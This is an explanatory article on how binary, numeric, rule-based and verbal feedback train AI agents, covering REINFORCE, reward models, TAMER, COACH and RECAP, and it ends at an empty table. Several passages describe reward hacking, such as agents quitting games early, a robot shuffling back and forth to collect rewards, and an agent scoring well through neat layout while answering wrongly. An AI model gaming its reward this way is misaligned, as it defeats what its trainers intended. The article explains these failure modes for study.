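# Binary, numeric, rule-based and natural-language feedback for training AI agents

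## What a feedback signal is and how it changes an agent

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A system, called an agent, acts, someone or something scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it will score better next time. The agent may be a robot arm choosing its next movement, a program playing a video game, or a language model choosing its next token (a word or a piece of one). The feedback need not begin as a score. People have trained agents with yes-or-no judgments, marks out of ten, programs that check an answer against a rule, and comments in plain English. All of these are feedback signals, and they differ in how much information they give about a mistake and in what a training algorithm can do with them.

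### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature (the state), turns the heater on or off (the action), and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that turns a temperature into a choice, starts out random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without ever being told when to heat.

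Even this toy needs more than the reward. At 65°F the reward is 0 whether the heater is on or off, yet turning it on is plainly the better choice, because rewards will follow once the room has warmed. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of the rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. Write Q(s, a) for the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then goes back to its policy. The advantage of the action is the difference:

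$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

At 65°F "on" has a positive advantage and "off" a negative one, though both earn an immediate reward of 0.

Language models fit a simplified version of this scheme. In the usual set-up, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state, the complete answer is one action that receives a single reward, and γ is 1. The policy also starts from a model that already writes fluently, whereas the thermostat learned from scratch.

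### How a number changes the weights

A policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Call them θ. The simplest rule for changing them goes back to Ronald Williams, who published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In this update rule, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. The reward minus a baseline, r − b, sets the size and sign of the change, scaled by a small positive step size α. The action therefore becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. When rewards arrive over many steps, the return replaces r. In either case, a judge's assessment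 of the action affects the update only through a single number.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the baseline, b, as a reference point. Suppose a judge gives marks out of ten and never goes below 6. Without a baseline, the update raises the probability of every action the agent tries, including bad ones, and better actions come out ahead only in the long run because their increases are slightly larger. With b = 7, a mark of 6 immediately lowers the action's probability. Subtracting b from the reward r reduces noise in the update, and it adds no bias so long as b is the same for every action in that state. The probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so they cannot all rise together, and the baseline's contribution averages out to zero. The natural choice for b is the value of the state, which makes r − b an estimate of the advantage.

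For example, a language model might attempt 17 × 24 four times and get it right once, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Under REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a variant that Lambert covers, the baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other three. The right attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four attempts were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the weights would not change. With this baseline, a right-or-wrong reward therefore changes the weights only on problems that the agent solves some of the time.

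A single number for a whole answer does not show which parts of the answer earned it. Working out which of many actions or words deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. For example, a ten-line calculation may contain one mistake. Leave-One-Out applies the same advantage to every token, so a wrong result counts against the nine correct lines as well. This partly evens out over many attempts, since correct lines also appear in attempts that succeed. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), best known for its use in training early chat models, instead trains a second network to predict the value at each token, which gives every token its own advantage. PPO also caps how far one batch of data can shift the probability of an action. Some forms of feedback leave far more of the credit assignment to the algorithm than others.

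### Learning a judge, and copying a correction

REINFORCE needs a reward for every attempt, and training takes many attempts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why people rarely supply these rewards directly: it takes too much effort, training would stall while waiting for them, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The usual solution is a reward model. People judge a sample of attempts, a network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as r. The policy can then train while people continue to judge attempts.

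Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, in which a person says which of two outputs is better. The standard link between preferences and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If R is the score that the network assigns, the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}$$

and training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of three points to 95%. Only the gaps matter: add 100 to every score and no prediction changes. For InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

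Reward models can learn from data other than preferences. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled right or wrong and predicts how likely an answer is to be correct. A process reward model learns from labels on each step of the reasoning. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

A reward model only approximates what its designers want, so an agent that maximises its score can do well without doing what they intended. This is called reward hacking, and it predates reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid penalties. Trainers of language models commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. This limits reward hacking, but Lambert regards some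 over-optimization as inevitable when the target is this imprecise.

A correction doesn't need a score. A person or another model writes a better answer, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to it. This is the same gradient as in the formula above, with the bracket fixed at 1 and an action that the agent did not choose. Such imitation can teach the agent an answer it has never produced, whereas REINFORCE can only reweight answers the agent already produces. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) describes the data for this kind of training as triples: the input, a critique of the first answer, and the revised answer. Early work discarded the critique once it had the revision. Later work included the critique in training so that the model learned how a comment maps to a correction, at the risk that it would follow mistaken comments just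 as readily. A critique can also be added to the prompt without changing the weights. The model then revises its answer, but it does not retain the lesson after the episode unless something stores it.

### Form, source, timing and scope

The format of a feedback signal varies independently of its source. In *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, Liu, Bai and colleagues sort feedback by source (the agent itself, outside tools and models, other agents, people) and list its format separately. Among the systems they class under code interpreters, some learn from a number and others work from text. People also supply numbers in some systems and sentences in others. A rule-based reward is also a bit or a number, and differs from other such rewards in that a program computes it. It still deserves separate treatment because a program can check every attempt with little effort,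 and any error in its rules will recur every time.

A signal's timing, meaning whether it arrives during or after the attempt, is also separate from its scope, meaning how much behaviour one judgement covers. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish judgements of single steps, segments and whole episodes. They note that judging a whole episode gives the person more context but leaves a hard credit assignment problem, while judgements of single steps are easy to learn from but tedious to give. One compromise they mention is to ask for judgements of single steps but batch the questions within an episode, so that the person sees each step in context. Another choice is when training uses the signal. *What and When to Distill* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many turns, treats this choice as independent of the signal's source.

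Someone must also choose how to convert feedback into a training signal, and this choice affects what the agent learns. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback as a measurement, such as a button press, which a system then converts into a form that can update a reward model. For example, REINFORCE without a baseline makes no change after a bad action if a thumbs-down is coded as 0, but makes the action less likely if it is coded as −1.

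A binary judgement and a pairwise preference both have two possible values, so people confuse them. A thumbs-down on the answer 398 means that it falls below some standard of acceptability, while a preference for 398 over 350 means only that it is the better of the two, even though both are wrong. Someone judging a single output has to remember the standard and apply it consistently, whereas a comparison supplies its own reference point. Kaufmann and colleagues count this in favour of comparisons, which they find less prone to bias and inconsistency. They also note that two attempts may be hard to compare if they began in different circumstances, and that each comparison conveys so little information that a reward model may pick up on the wrong feature. (They use "critique" for a direct judgement of one output, often just good or bad, whereas researchers on language models mostly use it for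 comments in words.) Ratings can be converted into preferences, since an answer with 5 points beats one with 2, but most trainers then discard the size of the gap. Meta used the gap in training the reward model for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

Feedback that no person gives directly still depends on human judgement. A programmer decides what a program checks. When a coding agent learns from whether its code passes a test suite, the tests reflect what the people who wrote them wanted the code to do. A language model that acts as a judge works from written instructions. The prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation, lists helpfulness, relevance and accuracy among the things to weigh, and includes an instruction not to favour an answer for its length. Simulated annotators are common in research because, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe,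 real people bring delays and unreliable labels. These simulated annotators typically work from a score or a reference answer that somebody settled beforehand. In all these cases, people made the judgement in advance, without seeing the attempts it would apply to. A rule therefore keeps rewarding a trick that its writers did not foresee, whereas a person who saw the trick could object to it.

### One wrong sum, four signals

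Suppose an agent calculates 17 × 24 by splitting 17 into 10 and 7, and writes 240 + 158 = 398. The first product and the addition are correct, but the second product should be 168, so the correct answer is 408.

If the feedback is "wrong", the learner can infer that 398 is not the product. The error could be in the split, in either of the smaller products or in the addition, but REINFORCE will lower the probability of the entire line, including the correct 240. An agent that can reread its own work may get further. *Seq@K* (2026) compares language models that make five independent attempts with models that are told after each failed attempt that it failed. On two coding benchmarks, this notice alone raised the scores of Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, by 17 to 26 points, because the model could work out why its code had failed. For two other models, the notice changed the coding score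 by at most 3.3 points. The weights stayed fixed in these trials, so the results show what a model can do with the word "wrong" when it retries, not what it would learn from it in training.

Now suppose a judge gives the attempt that answered 398 a score of 3 out of 10, which is poor but gives some credit. The learner cannot tell what earned the credit, which might be a sensible method or an answer within ten of the correct one. The direction of the update depends on the average score of the agent's attempts. If the average is 6, the advantage is −3 and training makes 398 less likely. If the average is 2, the advantage is +1 and training makes 398 more likely, even though it is wrong, because the other attempts scored worse.

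A program gives 0 for the answer and 1 for the layout. Kept separate, these numbers show that the layout is right and the answer is wrong. In the simplest scheme, the training algorithm adds them, so an attempt that reaches the correct answer, 408, in the wrong layout gets the same total of 1. An agent that never multiplies correctly can therefore get half of the available reward by setting out its work neatly, which is a simple form of reward hacking. The baseline partly corrects this, because once every attempt has the right layout, that point cancels and only the answer separates one attempt from another.

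The last kind of feedback is a comment, such as "7 × 24 is 168, not 158." It identifies the error and gives the correct number, so the learner only has to add 240 and 168. However, the learner must be able to read. The REINFORCE formula cannot take a sentence as input, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) points out that standard methods reduce scores, critiques and suggestions to one number, which can lose useful signal. Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the wording they preserve. Methods that preserve the most show the model the full critique during training. Others use the words only to select which outputs to imitate, or reduce them to a mark for each step (here, a pass for 240 and a fail for 158). Those that preserve the least reduce a whole comparison to a single number.

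How useful a comment is also depends on how well the critic understands the task. A critic who believes that 7 × 24 is 178 would direct the agent to the wrong answer, 418, however clear the comment was. On the rubric-graded benchmark in *Seq@K*, critiques from a critic without the rubric helped the agent fix about as many faults as simply trying again. When the critic had the rubric, the agent fixed many more.

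## Approving or disapproving a robot's actions as they happen

A person can train a robot much as people train dogs, by reacting to what it has just done, with one key for "good" and another for "bad". The trainer does not have to program anything or be able to perform the task herself, as long as she can tell good behaviour from bad. Because she reacts to individual actions, she also does much of the credit assignment. However, her key presses arrive a moment late, when a fast robot has already gone on to other actions. The algorithm also needs an assumption about what a press means before it can change the policy.

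### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent keeps a model, H(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer will approve if it takes action a in state s. At every time step, it checks whether she has pressed a key since the previous step. If she has, it adjusts H to bring the prediction closer to the feedback she gave. If she hasn't, it leaves H unchanged, because she may have looked away or may be satisfied. In either case, it then takes the action with the highest H in the new state.

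TAMER ignores any rewards that the task itself offers, and it does not add up future approval, because a trainer's judgement already takes an action's later effects into account. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A trainer who understands this can approve of reversing as soon as the car does it. The agent only has to predict her judgement. It does this by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and so avoids a long search for actions whose benefits come later.

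An agent that always takes the top-rated action never experiments at random, but it will try an alternative if the trainer presses "bad" often enough for the current action's H to drop below the alternative's. The method can miss a good action that the trainer does not know about.

To deal with late presses, TAMER treats the trainer's reaction time as random. The designer chooses a probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds, with no chance of a reaction faster than 0.2 seconds. If an action began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls between those times:

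$$c = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

In Mountain Car, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone made all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely.

Suppose a slower robot acts every quarter of a second and has just turned, driven forward and stopped when the trainer presses "good", which counts as +1. Under the same delay assumption, the stop overlaps the 0.4-second window for only 0.05 seconds, so it gets 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 of the credit. The table gives the other actions' shares, with invented starting values for H.

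| Action | Seconds before the press | Credit | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.50–0.75 | 0.250 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Drive forward | 0.25–0.50 | 0.625 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Stop | 0.00–0.25 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The model's prediction for this press is the average of the three H values weighted by credit, which is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The press was 1, so the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, each H rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × its credit. If the trainer meant only the forward drive, the turn and the stop have gained a little that they did not earn. Over many presses these errors tend to cancel, because a good action keeps appearing beside different neighbours. (The example stores a separate number for each action and state. Knox and Stone used a linear model over features of the state, so a press also changed the predictions for similar states.)

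Nine people trained Tetris agents by pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while a competing method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Algorithms that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared far more lines. One reached 586,103 lines per game, but it made no progress in the first 500 games and needed 3,000 games to peak. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained TAMER agents, which beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm over the first five episodes, after which the two did about equally well. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

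Approval therefore helps most at the start, and it is not always the quickest way to teach. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 students train agents both by pressing keys and by demonstrating the task at the controls. Demonstration produced better agents on average. Key presses worked better for students who had already demonstrated the task and for those whom the researchers told to press often. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that people need more practice at judging an agent than at steering one. Judging is still the only option when a robot has too many joints for a person to control.

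### Deep TAMER

The linear model in TAMER needs someone to choose useful features, such as the car's position and speed. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network that works from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the input is the two latest frames, or 51,200 pixel values. A network large enough to process them has far too many weights to train from a few minutes of one person's feedback.

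Most of the training therefore took place before anyone gave feedback. Warnell and colleagues collected images from random play and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. They kept the compressing half, which reduces the two frames to 100 numbers, and froze its 76,035 weights. Human feedback then had to train only a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and roughly 2,000 weights.

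They also used each press many times. The program stored it with the actions it might refer to, and went back to this store for an update every 10 time steps, while people pressed about once every 25. The delay window was much wider than in Mountain Car, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 frames per second, one press covered about 76 actions. For each of them the training minimised

$$w\,[H(s,a) - h]^2$$

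where h is the press and w is the action's credit. This compares the press with each action's own prediction, while the original TAMER compares it with a weighted average. In the example above, the stop already had an H of 0.8, so this rule would hardly change it, and most of the change would go to the forward drive.

Nine people practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, then each spent 15 minutes training a fresh agent to play Bowling. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes and that of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training, and the original TAMER, with five trainers, learned nothing useful from the images. However, Bowling suits this kind of training because it has only four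 actions and points come too rarely to guide a learning algorithm well, whereas a person can see at once that the ball is going the wrong way.

### Four readings of a press

If a trainer presses "good" as a robot turns towards a door, an algorithm could treat the press as a reward to collect, as an estimate of how well the robot will do in the long run, as a statement that turning was correct, or as a statement that it was better than what the robot usually does.

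Early systems treated presses as rewards. One was Cobot, a software agent that learned from the users of an online chat room. This invites reward hacking. If a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away, a robot can gain 0.5 every two steps by shuffling back and forth until the session ends, whereas reaching the goal stops the rewards. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that such "positive reward cycles" often lead to unintended behaviour. TAMER avoids them because it never adds presses together. Knox and colleagues compare a press to a noisy, slightly delayed version of the action's long-run value, Q(s, a).

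In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues read a press as a label that marks the action as right or wrong. They assume that the trainer labels correctly with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

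This is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. For a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, one "right" label makes the probability 80% and two make it 94%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out, leaving it at 50%. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips and the probability stays at 50%. The agent also learns from the task's own rewards and combines what it learns from both sources when it chooses an action.

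Griffith and colleagues report that their algorithm is robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them back into values, which Griffith and colleagues say their method avoids. The objection has some merit, but the count measures how sure the agent can be that an action is right, not how good the action is. Counting also works only if states recur. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the count with a neural network that generalises across states, and tested it in simulation.

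These methods also differ in how they treat silence from the trainer. With no labels, Δ in the formula is 0 and the probability is 50%, while TAMER makes no update. An algorithm by Loftin and colleagues instead treats silence as evidence, because some trainers give feedback only when they see a mistake and others only when they see success. It learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a numeric reward.

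### COACH and the moving standard

All the interpretations of feedback so far assume that a trainer would judge the same action in the same state the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers had actually programmed the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked through the green tiles, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest route avoiding green. In the third round, everyone saw the detour. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (high praise).

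People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that last round an average of +9.8, while those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. On average, then, people rewarded the step only if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior, and punished it otherwise. This resembles the advantage. Suppose the green route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. For a dog that nearly always takes the green route, the detour has an advantage of about +6. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, the same detour has an advantage of about −4. The match is not exact, because a detour by a dog that always takes detours has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it.

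MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading. If f is the trainer's feedback, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This is REINFORCE with the trainer's press in place of r − b, the reward minus a baseline. The algorithm needs no baseline and no model of the trainer, because it assumes that her feedback already reflects how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If her feedback does equal this difference, called the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

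For a fast robot, COACH applies each button press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. It uses an eligibility trace, a running sum of past gradients that is multiplied by λ at every step. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, a +1 or −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's influence in about half a second. A special +4 used λ = 0.9999, for which halving takes nearly four minutes. Each training session lasted under two minutes, so a +4 rewarded almost everything the robot had done.

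COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried, such as following a ball and driving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and kept forgetting what it had learned. In one test of TAMER, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still in front of the ball. When the trainer later approved with a single press, the robot drove off. TAMER had treated the burst of presses as a high score for staying, so the single press lowered that score. In COACH, any approval makes an action more likely. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the trials show that the method can work on a robot but are weaker evidence of how well it would work with ordinary users.

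In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a trainer's feedback does not fit the algorithm's assumption. They considered three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for each step, the advantage, and a score of 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other. They combined proofs with simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, and compared TAMER and COACH with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward. They also proposed E-COACH, a variant of COACH.

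| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Correct or not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Learns a poor policy | Works if it explores enough | Had difficulty in simulation |
| COACH | Can settle on the wrong policy | Can settle on the wrong policy | Should converge |
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | Worked in simulation, without a proof |

TAMER fails when the feedback is the immediate reward, because it looks only one step ahead and relies on the trainer to have considered later rewards. COACH also fails, because its update leaves out the discount factor γ and so counts later rewards in full. In one example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 at once. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH prefers it for every γ. E-COACH corrects this by multiplying the update at step t by γᵗ. These results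 assume perfectly consistent feedback, and Shah and colleagues note that people rarely give the immediate reward for a step.

### How people press in practice

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot learned by Q-learning from messages between −1 and +1, which people sent with a mouse and could attach to an object, such as the bowl. The instructions described all messages as feedback on what Sophie had done, yet 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No correct step leaves the robot in that state, so these people were apparently telling Sophie what to pick up next. An algorithm that applies such a message to the last action reinforces the wrong action. Knox and colleagues dealt with this by warning their students not to reward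 an action before it had happened. Later work by Thomaz and Breazeal instead gave people a separate channel for advice about the next action, which improved the agent's performance.

People also praise more than they blame. In Sophie's kitchen, 69.8% of the messages were positive on average, and most participants leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Some said afterwards that they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people may conclude blame has no effect, because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it. They proposed that the robot respond to a negative message by undoing its last action where it can, for instance by putting down what it has just picked up.

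A robot's appearance may add to this bias toward praise. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. The robot displayed either a cute face with large eyes or a plainer one. Participants pressed "p" for positive or "n" for negative as they watched. They gave the cute robot 2.65 positive presses for each negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plainer robot. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), so the effect of cuteness is unconfirmed. The general bias toward praise is clearer, since both faces received more positive than negative presses even though half of the recordings showed failures.

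Too much praise causes different problems depending on how an agent interprets a trainer's button presses. An agent that collects presses as rewards can end up in a loop. A TAMER agent whose first attempt earns praise will prefer it to everything it has not tried, and will keep repeating it unless the trainer gives blame. The policy-shaping formula assumes that a trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels are equally reliable, so it would give generous praise too much weight. Eggers and colleagues tried a modified TAMER that checks each press against the task's own reward. If a trainer praises too many bad actions, the program starts randomly turning some of the praise into blame. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, this raised the agent's scores, though they stayed below zero throughout the ten episodes. The method works only where a program can already score the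 actions, so it also loses one of TAMER's main advantages.

People also tend to give less feedback over time. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in several studies of TAMER, people gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the same but found that the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. The learning algorithm may explain the difference. A TAMER agent can become good enough within minutes, whereas Sophie improved slowly and in jumps. People also reported sending Sophie more messages once they realised the messages were helping.

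Fading feedback is harmless if the agent leaves its policy unchanged when it receives no feedback, as TAMER and COACH do. If presses count as rewards, silence after a good action is a reward of zero, and the agent gradually unlearns what it was once praised for. The chat-room agent had this kind of problem. Fading is expected if presses instead indicate an action's advantage, because an action that the agent always takes is no better than its average.

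Fewer presses still mean fewer corrections, so researchers have looked for ways to keep trainers involved. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, the agent was designed to perform worse whenever feedback slowed. Trainers pressed more, but the agent's performance suffered. Showing trainers how their agent compared with other people's produced both more feedback and better agents.

Li and colleagues also looked for signals that take less effort than a key press. They recorded the faces of 561 museum visitors, aged 6 to 72, who were training an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Only the key presses trained the agent during the visits. The researchers later trained a network to predict the presses from the faces, and in simulation an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would count,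 because these visitors exaggerated their expressions. Brain signals would take even less effort. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a voltage change that scalp electrodes can detect within half a second of a person noticing an error.

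## Marking a robot's whole attempt as success or failure

TAMER and COACH need a trainer who watches the robot throughout and reacts within seconds. Developers of large robot models called vision-language-action models (VLAs) often need a person only to mark each finished attempt as a success or a failure. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and outputs motor commands. Its developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it to copy demonstrations that people recorded by steering a robot remotely. A robot that only copies can at best match its demonstrations, and its small errors add up over a long task. Practice with feedback can improve its performance beyond what it learns by copying.

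### One label for thousands of commands

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained robots at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, on tasks that last 30 to 120 seconds. The robots receive 50 commands a second, or roughly 1,500 to 6,000 per attempt, and each command sets 14 numbers. The longest attempts therefore involve 84,000 numbers but receive only a single yes or no at the end, which makes credit assignment very hard.

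Labels are also uninformative when they are all the same, as when a robot never succeeds. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, say that such sparse rewards make reinforcement learning unstable and increase the number of attempts it needs. A language model can make thousands of attempts in parallel, but every attempt on a real robot takes time and adds wear to the hardware.

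The simplest way to use the labels is to keep the successful attempts and train the robot to copy them. This is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. It ignores the failures, and the robot also learns any fumbles in the successful attempts. Xiao and colleagues tried it on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and found that it did worse than their own method and failed to generalise to tasks left out of training.

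Their method freezes the VLA and trains a small network to adjust its commands, using the same reward of 0 or 1. Because the VLA already makes reasonable attempts, the small network gets some rewards of 1 early on. The VLA then learns by copying attempts that it began and the small network finished, which include recoveries from poor positions the VLA got into. On three other sets of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate of OpenVLA, an open model, from 91.8% to 99.2%.

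### RECAP, step by step

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), a method that learns from failures as well as successes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). It starts with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practises a task, and a person labels each attempt.

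The first step turns the label into rewards. If T is the last step of the attempt, the reward at step t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C_fail is a large constant. The table works out the returns, without discounting, for two invented attempts of five steps each, with C_fail set to 100.

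| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, success | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Return, success | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward, failure | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −100 |
| Return, failure | −104 | −103 | −102 | −101 | −100 |

At each step of a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps left, and it is far lower at every step of a failed one. The formula also gives the faster of two successes a higher return, even though the person marked each attempt only as a success or failure.

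These returns still penalise every command in a failed attempt. The second step therefore trains a value function, a separate network that looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts the return. It divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and learns to give a high probability to the bin in which the actual return fell. The value V is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. (Amin and colleagues rescale the values for each task to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.)

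The network can learn to separate a good moment from a bad ending because similar scenes occur in both good and bad attempts. Suppose the robot has a firm grip on a shirt, and from there half of its attempts end with a return of −2 and half with −102. The best prediction gives each of those two bins a probability of 50%, so V is −52, even in an attempt that later fails. If the robot then drops the shirt, V falls, which shows where the mistake happened.

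The third step measures these rises and falls. The advantage of what the robot did at step t compares the value then with the value 50 steps later, and counts the rewards in between:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V_{t+50} - V_t$$

For example, suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go, so V is −400 before rescaling. If 50 steps later it predicts 320 to go, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt in those 50 steps and V falls to −480, the advantage is −50 − 480 + 400 = −130.

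The fourth step reduces the advantage at each moment to a flag, which is positive if the advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. RECAP thus turns a single success-or-failure label for the whole attempt into a binary label for each moment in it. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from a round of practice counts as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they used 10%, so that only the quickest progress qualified.

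Finally, the policy trains with the flag as part of its input, written after the instruction as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It learns to reproduce the recorded actions, good and bad, under their respective flags. During deployment, the flag is always positive. The policy learns by imitation because policy-gradient methods like REINFORCE need the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for the part of this VLA that generates smooth movements. The team can repeat the cycle with new attempts. In each round, it retrains both networks from their original pre-trained versions, because continuing from the previous round could let errors accumulate.

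### Labels and takeovers

During some practice attempts, an operator watched the robot and took over by remote control when it went wrong. RECAP gives the operator's actions a positive flag whatever the value function predicts. Like a written correction, a takeover can teach the robot an action it has never tried. But Amin and colleagues note that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that even experts intervene inconsistently. They expect takeovers to fix large mistakes but not to improve finer qualities such as speed.

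They tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. They mainly measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final policies with a version that had the same pre-training and had copied demonstrations of the task but had not practised it.

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Throughput after practice |
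|---|---|---|---|
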